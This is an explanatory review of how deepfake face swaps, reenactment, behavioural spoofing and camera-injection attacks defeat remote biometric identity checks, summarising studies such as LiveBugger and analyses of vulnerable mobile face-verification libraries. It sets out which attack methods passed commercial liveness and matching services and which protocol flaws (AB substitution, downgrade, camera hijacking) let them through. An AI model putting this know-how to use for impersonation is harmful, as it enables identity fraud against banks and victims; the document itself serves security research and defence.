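# Deepfakes and behavioural spoofing against biometric verification: attacks, defences and their measured limits

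## How video and behavioural checks verify a person, and how their errors are counted

Remote identity verification confirms over a network that a person is who they claim to be. It has become a standard requirement for banking, government benefits and border control, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). The usual evidence is an identity document and a short selfie video, which customers record on their own phone or laptop. Some services add behavioural biometrics, which recognise people by how they type, move a mouse, touch a screen or walk. Khan, Devlen and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics*, trace the idea to a nineteenth-century study of telegraphy, in which dispatchers could tell operators apart by their keying rhythm.

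Attackers can forge both video and behavioural evidence. A deepfake is video, image or audio in which a model has synthesised or replaced a person's face or voice. A face swap puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head, while face reenactment animates a picture of the victim with someone else's movements. Behavioural spoofing means impersonating someone by imitating, replaying or synthesising their behaviour. Whether any of these attacks succeeds depends on the series of checks it has to pass.

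### One bank onboarding session

Suppose a customer opens a bank account from a phone. The app asks for a photograph of a passport, or reads the portrait from the passport's chip, and then records a selfie video. Separate software checks whether the document is authentic. The face checks begin when the video reaches the bank or its online verification provider.

In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial services of this second kind and described the order of their checks. Liveness detection comes first and checks whether the sample comes from a live person present at capture. It is passive if the customer does nothing special and active if the customer must respond, for instance by reading out digits or turning the head. A deepfake detector may come next, though most of the services in the study had none. Face matching comes last. Some vendors sell the matcher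 separately, in which case the liveness service returns one frame of the video for the bank to submit for matching, so the identity check uses only a single frame of the clip that passed the liveness check.

Other designs run the checks side by side. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, built one at Brno University of Technology and tested it against live face swaps. The browser only captures the webcam stream and displays instructions; a server analyses about 15 frames a second. Two detectors score each face for signs of synthesis while a separate module confirms that the customer has performed randomly chosen gestures in time. Another component compares the face in every frame with the face in the first valid one to detect a change of identity mid-session. To pass, the customer must complete every gesture before its timeout, and the combined detector scores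 must stay acceptable. A single high-confidence sign of synthesis permanently fails the session.

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) reduces the general bank onboarding decision to two functions. Face verification (FV) takes two images and returns Verified or NotVerified. Liveness detection (LD) takes a sequence of frames and returns Detected if it finds a live person and NotDetected if it doesn't. The bank accepts the customer when FV returns Verified and LD returns Detected.

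An attacker who holds the victim's document can generate, in real time, a video that looks like the portrait and moves as the attacker moves. The likeness satisfies FV and the movement satisfies LD, but neither function tests whether the face and the movement belong to the same person.

### Embeddings, similarity and the threshold

A matcher does not compare pixels directly, since two photographs of one person differ in almost every pixel. A feature extractor first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically a few hundred) that a neural network has learned to make similar for pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. The matcher then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The common measure is cosine similarity:

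cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In an invented example with embeddings of only three numbers, the passport portrait gives (2, 1, 2) and the customer's selfie gives (2, 2, 1). Both vectors have length 3 and the sum of their products is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. A stranger's selfie gives (−1, 2, 2), which also has length 3, and its similarity to the portrait is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the matcher accepts the customer and rejects the stranger. With a threshold of 0.9, it rejects both. Passport photographs can be years old and selfies can come from poor cameras in bad light, so genuine pairs often score well below 1, and a service that raises its threshold to keep strangers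 out will turn away some of its own customers.

### From keystrokes to a score

A behavioural check also turns raw data into a score and compares that score with a threshold. The raw data include the times at which each key goes down and comes up, the cursor's coordinates over time, and the readings of a phone's accelerometer as the hand moves. Software converts these into features, such as how long a person holds each key and how long they pause before the next.

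Suppose a user types "to", holding the "t" for 90 milliseconds, pausing for 60 and holding the "o" for 80. The account owner's stored profile has averages of 95, 70 and 85 milliseconds, with usual deviations of 10, 20 and 10. Dividing each difference by its usual deviation gives 0.5 three times, so the average distance from the profile is 0.5. Another typist's times of 120, 150 and 110 milliseconds give an average distance of 3. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two. Real systems use many more features and usually a learned model, but they still output one number for how well the sample fits one user.

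Mouse features need more care because the task shapes the movement. Fitts's law relates the time a person needs to reach a target to an index of difficulty, log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance to the target and W is its width. A button 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has an index of log₂(16), or 4 bits. The same movement time would suggest a faster user on that button than on a large button close by. Khan and colleagues therefore propose target width, distance and pointing accuracy as features for verification, and note that researchers have barely explored them.

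The model of the user is often one-class, meaning it is trained only on the owner's samples, because nobody can collect examples of every possible impostor. At account opening, the bank has no earlier typing or swiping from the customer to compare with, so a personal profile becomes useful only in later sessions. Behaviour can still help in the first session to check whether the capture looks genuine. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* covers the use of phone motion during a selfie both to separate genuine captures from spoofed ones and to verify a particular user.

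A service can run a behavioural check once, at login, or throughout a session. In *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, Subash, Song and colleagues link this choice to the kind of text available. At login, the user types a short fixed string, and one standard dataset of this type has 51 people typing the same password 400 times each. Checking throughout a session, known as continuous authentication, has to work with whatever the user types; another dataset follows 103 people at their own keyboards over two and a half years. Continuous authentication can detect when someone else takes over an open session.

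Repeated checks, however, raise more false alarms. If errors were independent, a check that wrongly rejects the owner 1% of the time and runs 100 times a day would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of days. Systems therefore need to accumulate evidence before they lock anyone out, which gives an intruder time. Users' behaviour also drifts over months. After reviewing 81 articles, Subash and colleagues concluded that current keystroke and mouse systems do not adapt to this drift and so reject more genuine users over time.

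### Where attacks enter

Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, identify eight points where an attacker can target a biometric system. The attacker can show the sensor a false sample, bypass the sensor by replaying a recorded one, tamper with the feature extraction or the features themselves, alter profiles in storage or in transit, corrupt the matcher, or override the final decision. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, gives a related map with nine points.

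Most of these points lie inside the bank's systems, so an attacker needs an ordinary computer break-in to reach them. When verification is remote, the first two lie outside those systems, because the camera, the keyboard and the device they plug into belong to the person being verified.

A presentation attack takes place in front of the sensor, as when an attacker holds a printed photograph, mask or screen up to a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the sensor's data with a prepared or synthesised stream before it reaches the verifier's feature extraction. This can be done with a virtual camera, a program that the phone or browser treats as a real camera. A deepfake can be used in either attack, played on a tablet in front of the lens or fed through a virtual camera. The injected version has no screen glare or moiré pattern to reveal it. Behavioural checks can be attacked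 in the same two ways. A person or robot can imitate the victim's strokes on a real touchscreen, or software can generate the touch events directly.

Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in the model itself. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered by optimisation so that a model decides wrongly, often with changes too small for a human to notice. It still has to reach the model through the camera or an injected stream. Unlike a face swap, which works by resembling the victim, an adversarial example exploits how a particular model computes its answer and may not resemble the victim at all.

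### What the attacker knows

A measured attack rate is hard to interpret without knowing what information and access the attacker had. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attackers on machine-learning systems by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture but not the learned parameters. White-box tests help find the worst case, and NIST includes adaptive attacks among them, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. These attacks are a much harder test of a defence than attacks by someone unaware of it.

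Li and colleagues gave their attacker no inside knowledge of the commercial services and only a single photograph of the victim, which for most people is already public. The equivalent for a behavioural check would be a sample of the victim's typing or, failing that, statistics on how people in general type. Mayrhofer and colleagues grade attackers by capability, from an ordinary user through a developer to an insider at the manufacturer, and by how much effort they can make, from an individual's to a nation state's. In their survey of the field, they found that researchers often assumed weak attackers and so reported optimistic security results.

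The weakest attacker is the zero-effort impostor, who claims another person's identity while presenting their own face or typing in their own way. A deliberate forger makes a sample to match the victim. Much of the confusion about how secure biometric systems are comes from treating measurements made with zero-effort impostors as if they also applied to deliberate forgers.

### Counting the errors

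The measures in common use differ in whom they count and in which component they test.

| Measure | Counted among | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR, false acceptance rate | Zero-effort impostors | Share accepted | Deliberate forgery |
| FRR, false rejection rate | Genuine users | Share rejected | All attacks |
| EER, equal error rate | Both groups above | Error rate at the threshold where FAR equals FRR | The threshold the service really uses |
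| APCER | Attacks of one type on a liveness detector | Share passed as genuine | Other attack types; the matcher |
| BPCER | Genuine samples at a liveness detector | Share rejected as attacks | Rejections by the matcher |
| IAPAR | Impostor attacks of one type on the full system | Share accepted | Other attack types |
| AUC | Pairs of one attack and one genuine sample | Probability that the attack scores as more suspicious | The threshold; how common attacks are |

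The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry certification scheme, gives the formulas for the first two:

FAR = zero-effort impostor transactions accepted / zero-effort impostor transactions conducted

FRR = genuine transactions rejected / genuine transactions conducted

A transaction may include several attempts and ends when the system accepts or rejects the user. The false rejection rate (FRR) also counts genuine users from whom the system never obtains a usable sample. The false acceptance rate (FAR) and FRR must be measured at the same threshold; otherwise a vendor could quote its FAR from a strict setting and its FRR from a lenient one.

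As the threshold rises, FAR falls and FRR rises. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. Researchers like it because it summarises a system's accuracy in one number. Few services would operate at that threshold, because accepting an impostor and rejecting a genuine customer do different amounts of harm. The stricter FIDO level for remote face verification, for example, requires a FAR below 1 in 3,000 but allows an FRR of up to 5% or 7%, depending on the source of the document portrait.

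A laboratory measures FAR by comparing each person's document with other people's stored selfies, so the figure estimates how often a stranger happens to look enough like the victim to be accepted. A FAR of 1 in 3,000 therefore indicates strong protection against a thief who uses a stolen passport with his own face, but it doesn't measure protection against a face swap, which the attacker makes from the victim's own picture. If a swap tool typically produces a similarity of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6, nearly every attempt passes the matcher, whatever the FAR. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would lower the FAR further but stop almost none of the swaps, and a threshold high enough to stop them would also reject customers with old passport photographs. The FIDO Alliance warns in its definition that FAR gives no information about a dedicated attack. FAR has the same limit for behavioural checks,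 where a model may accept a wide range of artificial samples that no real stranger would produce.

Testers measure a system's resistance to forgery by attacking it with forgeries. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) as the share of attacks of one type that a liveness detector passes as genuine, and BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) as the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. APCER is measured separately for each type of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. In the standard's example, two systems face ten types of attack. The first detects 90% of all attempts, because it stops nine types completely and misses the tenth every time. The second detects 85% of each type. The first is better on average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type can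 get past it every time. ISO/IEC also warns against applying a rate measured on one set of attacks to another, since nobody can list every artefact an attacker might make. The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so researchers who report APCER for injected video, as Firc and colleagues do, are using the measure outside the standard's scope.

Their test was also too small to estimate the rejection rate precisely. They report an APCER of 2.8% from 72 attack sessions and a BPCER of 11.1% from 36 genuine ones, or two missed attacks and four rejected genuine sessions. Four rejections in 36 sessions are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%, even if the sessions are treated as independent, and those sessions came from only six people.

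A forged face must pass the liveness detector and also match the document, so the detector's APCER alone doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. For the complete system, ISO/IEC uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), and Li and colleagues report a similar "overall evasion rate" alongside the pass rate for each stage. Multiplying the stage rates doesn't reliably give the overall rate, because results at the two stages may be correlated. If 60% of forged videos pass liveness detection and 50% pass the matcher, anywhere from 10% to 50% could pass both.

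AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. One of the Brno detectors reached an AUC of 0.878 on the opening seconds of each session, when the customer was sitting still. Given one random attack and one random genuine session, it would rank the attack as more suspicious about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a bank has to set a threshold, and two detectors with equal AUC can miss very different numbers of attacks when set to reject no more than 1% of customers.

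### Why half of the rejections can be honest customers

These rates don't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of rejections that are actual attacks does. If a service handled 100,000 sessions, 1% of them attacks, with an APCER of 2% and a BPCER of 1%, it would miss 20 of the 1,000 attacks and reject 980. It would also reject 990 of the 99,000 genuine sessions, so just under half of its 1,970 rejections would be attacks. If attacks made up 0.1% of sessions instead, the same detector would reject 98 attacks and 999 genuine sessions, and about one rejection in eleven would be correct.

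If the Brno rates held for the original mix of sessions, the system would catch 972 attacks, miss 28 and reject 11,000 customers. Only about one rejection in twelve would be an attack. The system's accuracy in its own test was 94.4%, but two thirds of the sessions there were attacks. With attacks at 1%, its accuracy would drop to 89%, while a system that accepted everybody would score 99%.

The same arithmetic shows which error to reduce first. Halving the APCER in the invented service, from 2% to 1%, stops ten more attacks and barely changes the number of rejections. Halving the BPCER spares 495 genuine customers from rejection and raises the share of real attacks among the rejections from a half to two thirds. That share affects whether the staff who review rejections keep taking alarms seriously.

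## How face-swapped and reenacted video passes liveness and face matching

Face swaps and reenactments both need a picture of the victim and a driving video in which someone else, usually the attacker, makes the movements. The two methods take different things from each input, and this affects which services they can get past.

### How a face swap combines two people

One of the first successful face-swap methods, from 2017, used one encoder and two decoders, according to *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025). The encoder compressed pictures of the attacker and the victim into a shared code, and each decoder learned to rebuild one person's face from that code. When the program passed the code for a frame of the attacker to the victim's decoder, the decoder drew the victim's face with the attacker's expression. The attacker needed video of the victim and had to train a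 new model for each new target.

Later methods work for any victim without retraining. Li, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *FaceShifter*, described one that later did especially well against commercial services. FaceShifter first runs the victim's photo through a face-recognition network to get an embedding. A second network extracts the head pose, expression, lighting and background from a frame of the driving video. It keeps this information as maps at eight levels of detail, because a single list of numbers would lose track of where things are in the picture. A generator then builds a new image from the embedding and the maps. In each layer it computes a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 at every location, and mixes the two:

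output = (1 − M) × driving-frame information + M × identity information

The mask gives the victim's identity more weight in areas where faces differ most, such as the eyes and mouth. The generator tends to erase things that covered the driver's face, such as hair or glasses, so a final network restores them. Repeating the process for every frame produces a video.

The way the generator learns explains why its output passes face matching. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

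L = L_adv + 10 × L_att + 5 × L_id + 10 × L_rec

L_att grows when the output departs from the pose, lighting and other attributes of the driving frame. L_rec applies when both inputs are the same picture, which the output should then reproduce. L_adv comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns during training to tell generated faces from real ones. The identity penalty is

L_id = 1 − cos(embedding of the output, embedding of the victim's photo)

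This is the same cosine similarity that matchers commonly use. If a generated face has a similarity of 0.4 to the victim's photo, the penalty is 0.6, and training adjusts the generator to reduce it. A bank's matcher is usually a different network trained for the same task, so a face that scores well on one tends to score well on the other. Fernando and colleagues tested several kinds of deepfake on face matchers and found that both swaps and reenactments could fool them, especially the lightweight matchers common on phones.

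One photo can be enough because the generator has already learned from large collections of other people's pictures how faces look from different angles and in different light. The photo only has to supply the victim's embedding. The generator will get some details wrong, since a frontal passport picture doesn't show the victim's profile. But if the attacker and the bank both work from the same document portrait, as Amada and colleagues assume, the bank doesn't have a picture of the profile either.

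### How reenactment animates a photograph

Reenactment keeps the victim's picture and makes it move. Li, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming*, write each output frame as

Aᵢ = D(M(Iᵢ), R(P))

P is the victim's portrait and Iᵢ is the current frame of the driving video. R extracts the appearance from the portrait, M extracts the motion from the driving frame, and D generates an image from both. The motion includes a compact code for the facial expression and a set of three-dimensional points for the position of the head. PersonaLive computes those points by applying the driver's rotation, scale and shift to the victim's points in a neutral pose, so the animated head has the victim's proportions and the driver's pose.

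An older method, the First Order Motion Model (FOMM), finds key points in both pictures, estimates how the area around each point has moved, and warps the photo to match. It then fills in whatever the photo doesn't show.

| | Face swap | Reenactment |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the victim's photo | Identity | Identity, hair, lighting and background |
| Taken from the driving video | Pose, expression, lighting and background | Pose and expression |
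| Left for the generator to invent | The victim's features in the driver's pose and light | Parts of the head and scene that the photo doesn't show |

A face swap usually leaves a boundary where the new face meets the original picture, and many detectors look for it. Reenactment doesn't paste in a new face, so detectors have to look for other signs, such as unnatural changes from frame to frame.

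### Why a live fake can answer a prompt

Face swapping and reenactment both compute each output frame from the attacker's current movements. When an app displays an instruction to turn left, the attacker turns left and the victim's face follows after a short delay. The movement does come from a live person responding to a prompt. A random prompt can stop someone who only has an old recording of the victim, but it doesn't stop a live swap, which the attacker can feed to the app through a virtual camera.

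Live swaps have visible weaknesses. Firc and colleagues list flicker, errors at the edge of the face, and a drift away from the victim's identity when the head turns far to one side. These reveal an attack only if the service checks for them. A liveness check that only confirms the head has turned will pass a badly rendered head, and a matcher that receives only one good frontal frame never processes the bad ones.

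### Six vendors and one photograph

A 2022 study by Li and colleagues tested how often such fakes pass commercial services. Their system, LiveBugger, sent fakes to services from six leading vendors in China, identified only by codes such as BD and TC. For this black-box attack, they used one photo of each victim, from a public dataset of faces collected from social media. They tested face matching against a different photo of the same person, so a fake couldn't pass just by reproducing the reference picture.

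LiveBugger used six generation methods. FaceShifter and one mode of FSGAN swapped faces, while FOMM, X2Face, ICface and FSGAN's other mode reenacted them. All six worked from one photo without retraining and ran fast enough that the services didn't time out.

The vendors offered up to four kinds of check. The two passive kinds used a still image or a silent video, and the two active kinds required the user to speak random digits (voice) or make random movements (action). The table gives the share of samples that passed every stage, including face matching. For fakes, it shows results for the most successful methods at each service.

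| Check | Services tested | Fakes that passed | Real samples that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 | Over 95% at CW and iFT, 78% at BD, 56% at TC | 97% at CW, 99% at iFT, 68% at BD, 42% at TC |
| Silent video | 5 | Over 90% at CW, over 40% at each of the others | 97% at CW, 25% to 72% at the others |
| Voice | 4 | Over 60% at BD, about 60% at CW with matching lips | Not measured |
| Action | 2 | Up to 80% at HW | Not measured |

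Face matching rarely stopped the fake videos. In one of the experiments, 93% to 96% of FaceShifter's videos and at least 99% of FOMM's matched the victim. The services were far better at stopping older attacks. When the researchers replayed pictures and videos to BD and TC, fewer than 5% passed.

An attacker who picked the wrong method could still fail completely. Nearly all of ICface's silent videos passed BD's liveness detection, but BD's deepfake detector stopped them all. FaceShifter did better than FOMM against BD and TC, the only vendors with a deepfake detector, while FOMM did better against ST and iFT. The 40% figure therefore applies to an attacker who can try several methods and keep the one that works.

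The voice checks ask the user to read out digits that an attacker can't know in advance. Three of the four services didn't compare the lips with the speech, so LiveBugger could take a video of someone moving their mouth and add a synthetic voice reading the digits. BD advertised a lip check but accepted a video in which the lips didn't move. TC required some lip movement but didn't check that it matched the speech. CW did compare lips with speech and rejected every mismatched video. But when FOMM transferred lip movements to the victim's face from a driving video of someone saying the digits, about 60% of its fakes passed, and asking for more digits made no difference.

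The action checks had a similar gap. When the researchers shuffled the frames of genuine videos, they found that none of the services checked whether each frame followed naturally from the one before. LiveBugger could therefore join ready-made clips of each movement in the order requested. HW passed about 80% of the best fakes whether it asked for one action or four. At TC, FOMM did slightly better on the action check than on the silent one. These results show that the services barely enforced their prompts. They don't measure how well a live attacker can follow prompts, because the driving clips were recorded beforehand.

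Li and colleagues then fed fakes into apps in real time. They got past three of four vendors' demonstration apps, counting an app as beaten if more than three of five attempts succeeded. The fourth app checked continuity between frames and easily caught videos made from joined clips. A continuous driving video lowered the app's confidence score for an attack from 0.99 to about 0.5, the detection threshold, but the researchers never fully got past it. They also attacked volunteers' accounts, with permission, in four widely used apps: an airline's, an insurer's, a financial company's and a city government's. All four attacks worked. These tests show that the attack was possible in practice, but five volunteers per app are too few to give a reliable success rate.

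The problem extended beyond the six vendors to services from companies in Germany, France and South Korea, which accepted between 52% and 90% of the fakes.

### Why some fakes did better than real videos

Some services accepted fakes more often than genuine samples. BD's image check passed 78% of the fakes and 68% of the real pictures. The deepfake detector in its silent-video check passed about 60% of the videos made with FaceShifter and 37% of the real ones.

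Much of the image result comes from how the researchers made the fakes. They started with real pictures that a service had rejected, often because of poor lighting or an awkward pose, and swapped the victims' faces into pictures that the same service had accepted. The fakes therefore had lighting and poses that the service accepted, while the genuine pictures used for comparison were a random sample. An attacker can also choose good conditions, so the attack is realistic, but the comparison doesn't show that swapped faces pass more easily than real ones under equal conditions.

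The silent-video result is harder to dismiss because the researchers chose the driving videos at random. But they used only five, and the choice of video strongly affects face swaps. In a separate experiment at CW, 96% of FaceShifter's fakes passed when the driving video could itself pass the check, compared with 51% when it couldn't. If a few of the five videos could pass the check themselves, that could explain much of the difference in the silent-video result.

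FOMM was less sensitive to the driving video, because a reenactment takes its lighting and background from the victim's photo. With photos that could pass BD's image check, 49% of FOMM's videos got through, compared with 26% for photos that couldn't. At TC the figures were 27% and 5%. Attackers control the driving video but often have to use whatever photo of the victim they can find. Combining a swap with a reenactment to correct a poor photo raised FOMM's success from 22% to 92% at BD, but only from 5% to 20% at TC.

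The services' pass rates also differed by gender and race. Li and colleagues submitted real videos in groups of 100, matched for recording environment. TC's liveness detector passed 78% of the women's videos and 46% of the men's, and BD's passed 96% and 74%. Both liveness detectors passed videos of white people more often than those of people of colour, by 67% to 43% at TC and 89% to 82% at BD. BD's deepfake detector, by contrast, passed 72% of the videos of people of colour and 58% of those of white people.

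The paper concludes that an attacker could exploit such bias by choosing victims from a group that passes more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment contained no deepfakes and directly shows only that some groups of honest customers were rejected more often than others. A separate test is needed to find out whether fakes of women would pass more often than fakes of men, especially for face swaps, where much of the final picture comes from the driver.

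### Adversarial training in the attacker's generator

Li and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes deepfakes better at getting past liveness services. In the fifth section of their paper, the term means training the attacker's generator against a discriminator, as in the L_adv penalty above, although it usually means training a detector on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The discriminator learns to recognise generated faces, and the generator learns to produce faces that the discriminator classifies as real. A deepfake detector does much the same job as a discriminator, so a generator trained to fool a discriminator may also be better at fooling a detector.

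The researchers compared versions of FOMM trained with and without a discriminator. Adding the discriminator raised the share of videos that passed BD's deepfake detector from 33% to 46%, and TC's from 59% to 69%. The gains at the liveness stage were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers could see no difference between the two versions' videos, so the discriminator had apparently removed traces that detectors respond to but people don't notice. They couldn't repeat the comparison with FaceShifter, which doesn't produce usable video without a discriminator.

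The experiment shows that this kind of training can strengthen a forger's generator. Because it left the vendors' detectors unchanged, it doesn't show whether training a detector on attacks would protect a bank.

### What has changed since 2022

LiveBugger's figures come from tests run before August 2022, when the researchers presented the study at the USENIX Security Symposium. Li and colleagues told the vendors, who confirmed the findings. One vendor has since announced a deepfake detection project, according to *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology*, published by Penn State, where several of the researchers worked. The services may now perform much better, or worse against newer fakes.

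Live face swapping has become easier. Firc and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that an attacker can set it up in minutes with free software, a consumer graphics card and one public photo. DeepFaceLive, a popular tool, still needs a model trained for each victim, but people share ready-made models of public figures. FaceFusion needs only reference pictures, and it can keep the attacker's hand visible when it covers part of their face. The researchers gave FaceFusion four photos of each victim, two of them taken slightly from the side, so their results don't show how well it works with a single photo.

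*From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured several swapping methods on a single high-end consumer graphics card. InSwapper, the model that FaceFusion ran in the Brno tests, produced 28.6 frames a second, close to an ordinary webcam's 30, with a delay of 0.05 seconds. But it processes each frame separately, which can make the face flicker.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. They can process many frames together, which keeps the face steadier, but until recently they were far too slow for live use. DreamID-V, from early 2026, managed 1.8 frames a second with a delay of 45 seconds. Luo and colleagues found that much of the computation was unnecessary because a face swap leaves most of the picture unchanged. In their tests, processing only an area around the face cut computation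 by about three quarters with little loss of quality. Their system, StreamingSwap, also uses fewer denoising steps and a shorter memory of earlier frames. It reaches 21.2 frames a second and remains stable for up to ten minutes. Its delay of 1.78 seconds would be awkward in conversation but might still be short enough for a liveness prompt that allows several seconds to respond.

Reenactment has also become faster. PersonaLive needs four denoising steps, where most earlier diffusion methods needed more than 20. It produces 15.8 frames a second with a delay of about a quarter of a second, while the diffusion methods it was compared with took between 7 and 15 seconds to respond. Those measurements come from an H100, an expensive data-centre processor. *Knot Forcing* (2025) describes real-time portrait animation on consumer-grade cards.

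These papers measure speed and picture quality, not success against a verification service, and better-looking video won't necessarily match the victim's face better. In tests by Luo and colleagues, output from the older tool, InSwapper, had an average similarity of 0.735 to the victim, compared with 0.577 for the newer StreamingSwap. StreamingSwap followed the driver's pose and lighting more closely and scored better on overall video quality. An attacker facing a strict matcher might therefore do better with InSwapper, though StreamingSwap might be more convincing to a person.

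### The Hong Kong video call

In the best-known deepfake fraud, reported by CNN in February 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out 25 million dollars after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Firc and colleagues cite the case as evidence that the threat to remote identity verification is real. It shows that criminals use synthetic video and that the losses can be large, but not how well face matching or liveness detection would have worked, because an ordinary video call doesn't compare the caller's face with a document or check for liveness.

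A Chinese tax fraud is more relevant to verification services. Li and colleagues cite a news report that a group used open-source deepfake software to get past a government-run face verification system and issue fake tax invoices worth $76.2 million.

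## How a false video stream replaces the camera, and how substitution is detected

Injected video has no screen glare or moiré pattern because no camera films a screen. Moiré appears when a tablet's pixel grid interferes with the grid on the phone's sensor. Injected video also lacks the texture of printed paper and the edges of a mask, since no camera films those either. A presentation-attack detector that checks for such traces therefore finds none.

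A deepfake detector may still find signs of synthesis in an injected video, but an attacker can instead inject a genuine recording of the victim. The identity-verification company Persona found that fraudsters were nearly three times as likely to inject videos of real people as AI-generated selfies, according to Biometric Update's *Persona's 2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026). Many of those people had been tricked into sharing a selfie, or had taken payment without fully understanding what it was for. A presentation-attack detector and a deepfake detector could both work perfectly and still pass such a video, because it shows a real face and no screen. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* therefore treats injection detection as a separate task concerning the path from the camera to the verifier.

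### Where the substitution happens

Attackers can replace the video at several points along that path.

| Class | What the attacker replaces | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual camera | The camera that the browser or app selects | The camera's name, or how it responds to changes of setting |
| Capture hardware | The physical camera, with a USB device that passes on video from another screen | Very little, because the computer lists it as an ordinary USB camera |
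| Emulator | The whole phone, with a program that imitates one on a computer | Missing or implausible hardware details |
| Altered app or device | The software that passes frames from the camera to the face check | Signs of tampering with the app or operating system |
| Altered traffic | Pictures or results on their way to the server | Data that don't match what the phone captured |

Biometric Update's *Video injection attacks* describes the USB devices, as well as code that interferes with the camera from inside a web page. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined eight injection tools, collected mainly from darknet forums, Telegram and other social media. Four intercepted an app's requests to the camera, and three installed a virtual camera in the operating system. The eighth combined a simulated device with pictures drawn over, or copied from, the camera's own.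 Three were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000.

Encrypting the connection between the phone and the server keeps outsiders from reading or changing the data, but it doesn't protect against an attacker using his own phone.

### Face libraries that trusted the phone

App makers often buy their face check as a library, a package of ready-made code. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, analysed 18 such libraries for Android. They assumed an attacker who had a photo of the victim and fully controlled his own phone, but had no deepfake software. Eleven of the 18 had an insecure design or implementation.

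Some of the libraries ran everything on the device, which is more common on equipment that doesn't belong to the customer. Others used the phone only to guide the user and upload the whole video for the server to check. In most mobile apps, the phone ran the liveness check and then sent one to three frames to the server. This is cheaper and works better on a poor connection than uploading a video, which might have a hundred frames or more. It also lets a customer who fails one movement repeat only that movement.

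The mixed design is weak because the liveness result comes from a device that the attacker may control. In some libraries, the phone set the movements to request or the score needed to count as live, so an attacker could make the test easier. Some accepted an empty list of movements. Others returned the liveness result and the customer's picture separately, so an attacker could pass the check with his own face and then replace the picture with the victim's. Encrypting the result didn't prevent this if the picture was sent unprotected.

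A better protocol computes a code from both the result and the picture, so that changing either one makes the code invalid. The server must also choose the movements and check that the video contains them. But if the key used to compute the code is stored in ordinary app code, an attacker with full control of the phone may be able to extract the key or make the app compute a valid code for a false picture.

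*Living a Lie* (2024), by the same team, then searched 18,096 apps for these libraries. It identified 802 apps that used one, with more than 100 million downloads between them, and estimated that the weaknesses affected about 40% of these apps. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, where the researchers work, put the number of apps with a vulnerable library at around 300. The number that an attacker could have defeated may be lower, because an app can contain risky code but its maker may have chosen the library's safer options or added checks on its own server.

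### Passing with one face and matching with another

A larger survey, *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), found the same kinds of fault. It covered 43,422 popular Android apps collected in May 2021. The survey's tool, XFVSChecker, searched each app's code and privacy policy for terms related to faces and verification. It found 2,213 apps that captured a face on the phone and verified it on a server. These apps made up 6.9% of those from Xiaomi's Chinese store and 0.6% of those from Google Play. Of the 2,213 apps, 95.3% used at least one of the same 14 libraries.

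The researchers then examined more than 80 apps by hand and found that every one was vulnerable to at least one attack. They had chosen the apps to represent the main libraries, so the result isn't an estimate for all apps, and it applies more to China than to Europe or the United States. They picked 12 well-known apps from this set to illustrate four kinds of attack.

In the simplest attack, the attacker skips the liveness check on the phone. The app of USAA, an American insurer and bank, asked users to blink, but its server didn't check for liveness, so a single photo of the victim was enough. In an AB attack, person A passes the liveness check and the attacker then sends the server a picture of person B. Eight of the 12 apps were vulnerable to this. In a downgrade attack, which worked on four apps, the attacker changes the settings to get an easier check. Alipay, a Chinese payment app,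 normally asked users to make random movements, but its server also accepted a silent mode that ordinary customers never encountered. The fourth attack, camera hijacking, feeds the app a prepared video. All 12 apps were vulnerable to it in theory, provided the video was good enough.

Only camera hijacking depends on making the phone's liveness check give a wrong result. In an AB attack, the check is correct because A is alive and in front of the camera, so a more accurate model on the phone would not help. The flaw is in the protocol, which allows one face to pass the liveness check and another to go to the matcher. However, many of these attacks worked only because the server's own liveness check was weak or missing, so a better model there might have rejected the substituted photo.

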